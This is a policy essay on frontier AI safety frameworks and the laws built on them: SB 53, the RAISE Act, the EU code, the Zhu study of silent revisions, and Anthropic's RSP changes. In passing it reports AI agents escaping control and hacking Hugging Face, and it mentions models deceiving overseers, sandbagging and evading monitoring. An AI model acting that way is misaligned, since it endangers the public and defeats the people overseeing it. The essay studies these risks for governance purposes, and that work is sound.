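Several frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets a company judge its risk, or relax its safeguards, by comparison with what competitors have released. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

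The Frontier Model Forum defends this kind of flexibility. According to Stelling and colleagues, it argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. The argument has some force, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a company that withholds its own loses customers and may prevent very little harm.

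When several companies have such a clause, one company's lower standard can justify lower standards at the others, and each could relax its safeguards without breaking its own policy. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges how dangerous its rival's model is, and it has a commercial reason to find that the rival has been careless. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the companies may need some way to coordinate.

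Uncertainty about testing is a better reason to keep frameworks flexible. Nobody knew in 2023 which tests would best predict that a model could help a terrorist, and few people would want a company to keep using a test it had found useless. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn. It suits regulators and investors much less, because they need to tell whether the company has done what it promised.

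The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the frameworks "the most detailed form of voluntary organisational risk management currently in use", but says their effectiveness is uncertain. They typically lack the explicit numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power, and they cover some existing harms less thoroughly, such as sexual images made without consent. Few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply, partly because the frameworks are new, little information is public and no standard audit exists.

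## How did company practice become law?

On 29 September 2025 California became the first American state to require frontier safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, makes the largest developers publish a framework and follow it. In the act's opening findings, the legislators openly base the requirement on company practice. They call the frameworks "an industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily, and complain that not every developer reports consistently or in enough detail.

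"Voluntarily" overstates the companies' initiative. Most companies with a framework had published it to meet the Seoul summit's deadline, so the documents legislators cited as the industry's own practice were ones that governments had asked for.

### The stricter bill that failed

Exactly a year before SB 53 became law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would also have required a written safety protocol, but it would have regulated conduct too. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable harm, hire an outside auditor every year, and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

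The industry fought SB 1047 hard, and the shutdown requirement was among the most controversial of its provisions. According to CSIS, experts said even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

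Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of computing power and adds a revenue test, which leaves out more developers. An earlier draft would have had the Attorney General alert the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but legislators dropped that provision. So the fate of each bill probably depended more on how heavy its duties were than on which models it covered.

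### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

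A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics.

| Topic | What the law leaves to the company |
|---|---|
| Standards and industry-consensus best practices | Which to adopt |
| Capability thresholds | Where to set them and how to test for them |
| Safeguards | Which ones, and how strong |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | What result would stop either |
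| Outside assessment | Whether to use it, and for what |
| Updates to the framework | What triggers one, apart from a yearly review |
| Security of unreleased model weights | How strong a thief to defend against |
| Critical safety incidents | How to detect and handle them |
| Internal governance | Who is responsible, and with what power |
| Risk from the company's own use of its models | How much is tolerable |

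SB 53 closely resembles existing company frameworks but omits some of their elements. Of the nine elements that METR identified in those frameworks, the law clearly covers five: thresholds, safeguards, security, oversight and updates. It does not require the other four, which are conditions for halting release, conditions for halting development, a schedule of tests, and tests that draw out a model's full ability. Each of those four was missing from at least three of the twelve companies' frameworks. The law therefore tends to require what nearly all the companies were already doing, although it also requires thresholds, which three companies lacked.

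SB 53 goes beyond common practice in a few places. It covers risks from models that a developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades its overseers. It also excludes harmful information from catastrophic risk only if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. Availability from a rival's chatbot is not enough. Marginal-risk clauses rely on that comparison with rivals. SB 53 does not ban them from a framework, but a company that used one could still be creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

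The most important addition is that a large developer must comply with its own framework. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked mainly embarrassment. Now the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company may still change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The California Legislature did not define a good justification or forbid changes that weaken safeguards.

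Model cards and system cards also became part of the law. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a "transparency report" giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can comply by putting this information in a system card or model card. The required contents overlap with parts of the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018, but they don't include separate results for different groups of people, which was central to that proposal. The law encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

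Other duties give the state some information directly. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must send the office summaries of the risks from internal use every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that they choose. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation.

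Before passing SB 53, legislators weakened its two strongest means of enforcement. According to CSIS, they added a requirement in July 2025 that companies hire an outside auditor, then cut it from the final text. They also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A single $1 million penalty is a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, so much of the law's force depends on bad publicity.

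### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost provisions in a similar way. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. An early version required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers, and a later one still prohibited the release of models that posed too high a risk. The final law has none of these provisions, though it kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53's.

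The EU produced a similar document through a different process. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter explains how providers can meet duties that Article 55 of the AI Act leaves undefined. Signatories must write a framework, as in California, but the code specifies its contents in more detail. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also define levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, state which levels are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. The code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for evaluators to run most tests.

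| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same test as SB 53 | Over 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the AI Office |
| Bars release if risk is too high | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Outside assessment | Yearly audit | Disclose any use | Disclose any use | Required, with exceptions |
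| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Highest fine | 10% of the model's computing costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

The EU code still leaves much to the company's judgment. The company decides what level of risk is acceptable, but must explain its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. It can go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find suitable experts. Companies complained that even these requirements went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework."

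### Nine instruments compared

CSIS compared nine attempts to govern frontier AI, up to June 2026. Six were state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, and bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the EU code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments, and a model transparency law that Anthropic had proposed to legislators during debate over the state bills. Under all nine, developers would write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce severe risks.

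They agreed much less on whom and what to regulate. The EU's computing-power threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the EU also covers risks to fundamental rights. American bills generally cover only disasters that cause dozens of deaths or $1 billion in damage. CSIS estimates that the threshold in SB 53 would cover just three models, from xAI and OpenAI. That estimate is probably too low, since Anthropic publishes a framework to comply with the law. Companies do not disclose how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't reliably tell who is covered.

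Modest bills that mirrored company practice became law, while the strictest bills failed or lost their strictest provisions before passing. Illinois's SB 315 is an exception because it kept a requirement to hire outside auditors.

CSIS attributes the agreement to coevolution, in which the same companies, academics and campaigners advised legislators in several places at once. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 before working on the EU code, and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write both the EU code and an expert report for California. CSIS also describes a "lock-in effect". Once SB 53 had passed, the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly became more like it. A draft federal bill from June 2026 has the same core and would block state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it, the template could become harder to improve, because states could no longer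 try out stricter versions.

Coevolution is a good account of how ideas travelled, but it explains little about who had the most influence. The deletions are better evidence of that. Legislators repeatedly proposed audits, shutdown powers and limits on release, then dropped them when companies objected. They kept the written framework, which the leading companies already had. In Edelman's account of employment law, judges slowly came to accept what employers had built, whereas California's legislators wrote company practice into the statute itself.

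SB 53 also refers developers to each other's practices. The first of the ten topics is how a company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the companies subject to this requirement are largely the ones that create those practices. If the leading developers improve their practices, a framework that ignores the improvement will look out of date, but the clause does not prevent them all from lowering their standards.

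### The case for starting with what was feasible

Legislators were arguably right to begin this way. SB 1047 would have done more, but it never became law. SB 53 did, and it made frameworks much harder to abandon. A large developer could have deleted its framework in 2024, but it would now face a penalty for doing so.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives a further reason. Policymakers face what it calls an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may write ineffective rules into law, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. Because developers have most of the technical expertise, they design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies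 then check the developers' claims.

SB 53 contains the first half of that bargain but little of the second. The state receives incident reports, employee complaints and summaries of internal risks, but no official gains the power to test a model or inspect a laboratory. The audit that might have filled this gap was left out of the final law. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to get better at evaluation and make sure the government is told enough about serious incidents. It treats the level of detail in frameworks as something the state has yet to decide.

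Some of the people behind the report had a stake in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, helped lead the earlier expert report that first proposed it and now works for Anthropic. Another writer has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, which don't make its argument wrong but do show how few people write, apply and assess these rules.

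Starting from existing practice seems defensible if the law can become stricter as evidence arrives, but SB 53 is disappointing in this respect. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That keeps the list of regulated companies current, but nothing requires a similar review of what those companies have to do.

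### A company judged by its own document

The duty to follow one's own framework caused a dispute within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, just over a month after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against misuse by people and against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its overseers, hiding its capabilities or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI released the model without the misalignment safeguards.

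The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. It read the framework as requiring the misalignment safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, which would include this model because OpenAI had treated it as High.

OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this and relied on tests of related abilities and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it complied with SB 53.

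Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had backed SB 53, wrote that the clause did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also doubted OpenAI's factual claim, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already ranked first on a public measure of how long a task a model can complete on its own.

The critics seem to have the better argument about the wording. A condition as important as autonomy would normally appear beside the requirement it limits, and OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release. It is harder to say who was right about the facts. But OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it, chosen the tests and judged the results, and outsiders had no independent way to check its choice of tests or its judgment of the results.

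SB 53 provides two possible charges in a case like this. The first is making a materially misleading statement about compliance, but the law excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI could use that defence. The second is failing to comply with the framework, which has no such exception, so an honest misreading would still be a violation. The law does not specify how a court should interpret an unclear framework. In contract cases, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule here would have favoured the Midas Project.

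No court has had to rule on OpenAI's reading. The Attorney General's office said it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the release appears to be public. Other developers therefore still do not know whether that reading was acceptable.

### Why a vague promise is safer

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives every company's lawyers a reason to avoid precise wording. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to make 10,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards and to delay release if more than five succeed. It runs out of time after 8,000 attempts and releases the model. A second developer promises to test its safeguards "thoroughly" and makes 500 attempts. The first developer has plainly broken its framework, even though it tested 16 times as much, and the state would struggle to prove that the second developer broke its own.

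Some pressures push companies to be more specific. Evaluators such as SaferAI mark down vague frameworks, and large customers may want definite answers before they sign a contract. A regulator could also decide that an empty description doesn't count as a description. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, so the legally safest wording is usually the loosest that still mentions each topic.

A company can also keep its voluntary policies and its legal duties in separate documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The framework covers the risks in the statute, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and describes how Anthropic tests for them, protects its models and responds to incidents. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary policy that could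 exceed or differ from what regulators required.

A separate voluntary policy leaves room for higher targets than a company would set if it could be fined for missing them. But these stricter promises may fall outside the duty to comply, which covers the framework a company publishes under SB 53. If so, Anthropic could break its voluntary policy without automatically breaking the law, though it still could not make misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk.

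Having two documents can also make it unclear which one applies, as happened in the dispute over the missing risk tiers in OpenAI's system cards. Readers have to find that out before they can judge whether a company kept its commitments.

### California sues under older laws

California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over a different matter and on different legal grounds. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November, after experimental OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws and does not mention SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other concerns public nuisance, or interference with rights that a whole community shares, and has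 traditionally covered things like pollution and blocked roads.

The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing and then ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising secure testing and robust monitoring while failing "to comply with its own internal policies". This alleged failure resembles a breach of the duty in SB 53, but the state can use it as evidence of deception under the Unfair Competition Law.

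Older, general laws have practical advantages for the state over SB 53. The only remedy SB 53 gives the Attorney General is a civil penalty. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and the break-in injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring may also count, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the general laws, the state also does not have to show that OpenAI broke a particular clause of a document OpenAI wrote.

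SB 53 could still be relevant to the case. It leaves a developer's other legal duties intact, and the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices generally lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes. When Bonta's office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), it said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws.

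The investigation has already produced information that the public did not have. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of obstruction, alleging in its complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

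The penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If the court instead counted each misled user as a separate violation, a million users would bring the total to $5 billion.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. His first point is close to a defence of common practice, which Learned Hand rejected in the negligence case *The T.J. Hooper*. But Hand's reasoning would not bind a Californian judge applying nuisance or unfair competition law.

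Private groups are using the same law against the wider industry. Four days before the state sued, four non-profits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The non-profits argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand. The non-profits could not seek penalties under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can.

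The state's case is at an early stage, and no ruling has been reported on whether the older laws cover this kind of conduct. A settlement could matter as much as a judgment. If it listed the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI had to maintain, other developers would have their first concrete indication of what California considers adequate.

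## Have the frameworks become stricter or weaker as companies revised them?

SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification, but companies were loosening their frameworks well before the law took effect. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the changes that altered what an existing commitment required, 75 per cent weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies' explanations left out most of their changes, or described them too vaguely for a reader to tell what had changed.

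### Measuring what companies leave out

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks, and any changelogs, blog posts or other material the companies published to explain revisions. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement that bound the company to a practice, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may", and matched each commitment to its counterpart in the next version. Zhu treated a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what a test result would lead to.

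Zhu counted a material change as announced if someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partially announced if the explanation named the commitment or its general subject but not the direction. For example, Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions became less frequent. A change was silent if the explanation did not mention even the subject. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 revision added a footnote that ordinarily exempts some modified versions of less dangerous models from extra safety measures, and none of the twelve items in its changelog refers to it.

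The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the explanation does not identify. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number that are silent, then

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*, and lenient rate = *S* / *M*.

OpenAI made 42 material changes in its revision. It fully announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not mention 10. That means it did not fully announce 24 of the changes, or 57 per cent, and did not mention 24 per cent at all. Across the eight revisions that came with any explanation, the corresponding rates were 64 per cent and 30 per cent.

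| Revision | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them | New commitments | Strict silent rate | Lenient silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 82% | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 93% | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | 94% | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 74% | 8 | 75% | 41% |
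| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 38% | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 46% | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 69% | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 73% | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI first to second draft (February 2025) | 100% (one change) | 0 | No explanation | No explanation |
| xAI second draft to August 2025 | 63% | 7 | No explanation | No explanation |
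| xAI August to December 2025 | 25% | 5 | No explanation | No explanation |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 71% | 10 | No explanation | No explanation |

No single company explains the overall result. When each company is left out in turn, the 75 per cent figure ranges from 67 to 78 per cent. It is lowest without Anthropic, whose two revisions in the table account for 103 of the 230 weakenings.

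The 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 new commitments, though. If all of them counted as strengthenings, weakenings would make up 48 per cent of all material changes. Counting them that way would be too generous to the companies, because even a statement of what a company "may" do is classed as a commitment. The count also gives every change equal weight, so dropping a promise to pause training counts the same as holding a meeting less often.

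Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, which counts a change as announced only if the company made its direction clear, 70 per cent of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, which requires only a mention of the subject, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes, since the people who write changelogs may simply be keen on whatever is new. The pattern still resembles the symbolic compliance that Edelman described.

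Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 of its framework runs to more than 14,000 words, but it leaves 58 of 86 material changes unidentified on the strict measure. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, is a much better way to show what changed. Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, and it did not publish one for version 3.0. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with an altered file under the same version number. The altered file no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones.

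SB 53 requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks but not to list what changed. The strict rate was 60 per cent for revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent afterwards, although eight revisions are too few to judge the law's influence. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it makes the framework stricter or weaker. This would take little extra work, since whoever edits the framework already knows what they changed.

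The figure for weakened commitments is more reliable than the figure for unannounced changes. Claude models coded the documents first and Zhu reviewed the doubtful cases, but no other person checked the work independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 items, they agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. They agreed much less on whether the company had announced the change, with a score of about 0.6, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. All the coders followed rules that Zhu had written. Under one rule, a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment counted as a weakening. Without those mixed changes, the share of weakenings falls to 70 per cent.

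Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, though the results are not favorable to it. A more important limit is that Zhu, like Stelling and colleagues, studied only what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

### When a number disappears

Companies often removed the numbers that had made their thresholds checkable. Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 described AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure or comparison period. DeepMind's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Stelling and colleagues also noted the change in wording when they compared the versions.

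A smaller edit to the same sentence may matter as much. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up research in this way, and the new one covers only a model that "has been used". Showing that a model was capable of this used to be enough to reach the threshold, but now a company reaches it only after the acceleration has happened, so any warning comes late.

xAI removed a number in June 2026. Its previous framework allowed release if a model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The new one applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with "a margin of security" to each risk. "Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term, so the change may reflect an effort to comply with European law. The old limit was very lenient, and losing it may not have made any model more dangerous. But an outsider with access to the model could have checked whether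 it met that limit, and nobody outside xAI can check a margin that the company does not state.

### Judging risk by what rivals do

Marginal-risk clauses became broader and more common over the same period. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival threatening imminent global catastrophe. The second version extended this permission to cases where any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI policy research organisation GovAI. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 and Google DeepMind did so in September 2025.

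An example with invented numbers shows how such clauses could weaken a whole industry. Suppose two developers both start with a risk score of 100, and each policy lets its company accept up to 10 per cent more risk than its riskiest rival. The first developer relaxes its safeguards and rises to 110. The second may then go to 121, and the first to 133. After *n* revisions the limit is

100 × 1.1ⁿ.

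The risk level passes 200 at the eighth revision and 1,000 at the twenty-fifth. At every step, the company revising its policy can truthfully say it is only slightly riskier than its rival.

The result depends on the baseline. If each developer could go only 10 per cent above the original score, the limit would stay at 110. If each could only match its riskiest rival, the limit would not compound, but one reckless company at 300 would let all the others rise to 300. The clauses at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not state a percentage, so the process would be less mechanical than in this example. The limit could still rise gradually if companies compare themselves with their rivals' latest models and decide for themselves what counts as a small difference.

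The argument for these clauses is that a careful company can make the world less safe by withdrawing its model. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one have equal numbers of users, and the careful model creates 100 units of risk while the careless one creates 300, for a total of 400. If the careful developer withdraws its model and a share *s* of its users moves to the rival, the total becomes 300 + 300*s*, which is more than 400 if over a third of them switch. That seems likely if the two models are similar.

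This is a good argument for keeping a well-protected model on the market, but a weaker one for reducing its protections, because a careful developer that copied its rival's safeguards would raise the total to 600. To justify the reduction, the developer would also have to show that it could not compete with its safeguards in place.

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adds some procedure for when the company relies on the comparison with competitors because risk across the industry is high. The company must publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. These rules make the company's reasoning easier to criticise, but they do not set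 a maximum level of risk.

### What Anthropic dropped in version 3.0

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which other companies used as a template, committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. In October 2024, version 2.0 softened this promise. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and executives could approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of that change in the explanation Anthropic published. Some duties to pause remained until Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

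| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop training a model until the required security is in place | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all comparable rivals have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |
| Theft of models by hostile states | Stronger security required at a higher capability level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Planned for two levels beyond current models | Planned for the next level only |
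| Models that automate AI research | Two thresholds, with a duty at the lower one to show how Anthropic had reduced the risks | The higher threshold only, without that duty |
| Deleting a model it cannot secure | Promised | Not mentioned |

Version 3.0 reduced what Anthropic had promised to do once models became more dangerous and safeguards more expensive, but it did not reduce the safeguards already in use.

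In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so governments had not taken over making every developer comply. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cited, found that its own top security standard, SL5, is "currently not possible".

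The second reason is the most convincing, because a promise to pause puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals face no similar duty. The first explains why Anthropic found it hard to persuade others, but it is a weaker explanation of why Anthropic should promise less itself, especially since the company says it had handled unclear cases by applying the safeguards anyway. The evidence for the third is also weaker than it looks, because the next security standard in the old policy corresponded to RAND's SL4, a level below the one that RAND called impossible.

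Williams and Freund report another argument for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because admitting it could force the company into very costly measures or a pause. Any threshold that a company applies to itself has this problem. One solution is to remove the consequence, and another is to let someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

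### What it added, and how people reacted

Version 3.0 requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, the report covers all of Anthropic's public models together, and some that only its staff use. It gives an overall level of risk and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its progress in public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported in October 2026 that the company had completed one goal three months early. The goal was an internal method that finds at least as many ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders in its paid bug-hunting programme.

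Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research) and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own executives and oversight bodies decide whether the public version omits that much. When review is required, Anthropic must choose expert reviewers who have no financial interest in the company, show them an almost complete report and let them publish their criticisms.

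Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more positively. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options when it could not meet its own requirements. It could pause and fall behind, invoke its marginal-risk clause and argue that it was adding little danger, or drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. They preferred the third option and thought a pause had always been unlikely. But they noted that the old policy began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals were lax, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that it will raise if rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead.

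Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, wrote that anyone who had believed in Anthropic's policy would "probably feel pretty betrayed", as quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had expected such reactions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise.

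Both sides have a point, because the escape clause existed but was in a footnote, while the main text described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression this gave. If the company benefited from that impression, people can fairly hold it to the stronger reading of its promise.

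Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more transparent. Four companies in Zhu's study revised their frameworks later in 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened, and xAI and Naver did the reverse. Meta changed its response to a "High" risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but it now requires strong evidence that the safeguards will withstand deliberate attacks. Its revision also added 57 commitments, more than any other revision Zhu traced.

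### Where safeguards became stronger

The best evidence that a framework changed what a company did is Anthropic's adoption of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in May 2025. These safeguards are for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had published a plan for four layers of protection in October 2024. Access controls would tailor the safeguards to the type of user, and automatic filters called classifiers would check requests and answers in real time. Slower monitoring would re-examine conversations later, and staff would quickly patch any new method of getting past the filters.

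Anthropic says that having to comply with its policy led it to build better classifiers, and that the safeguards proved affordable. It also says that some other companies, which it does not name, have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the general claim, finding that several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025.

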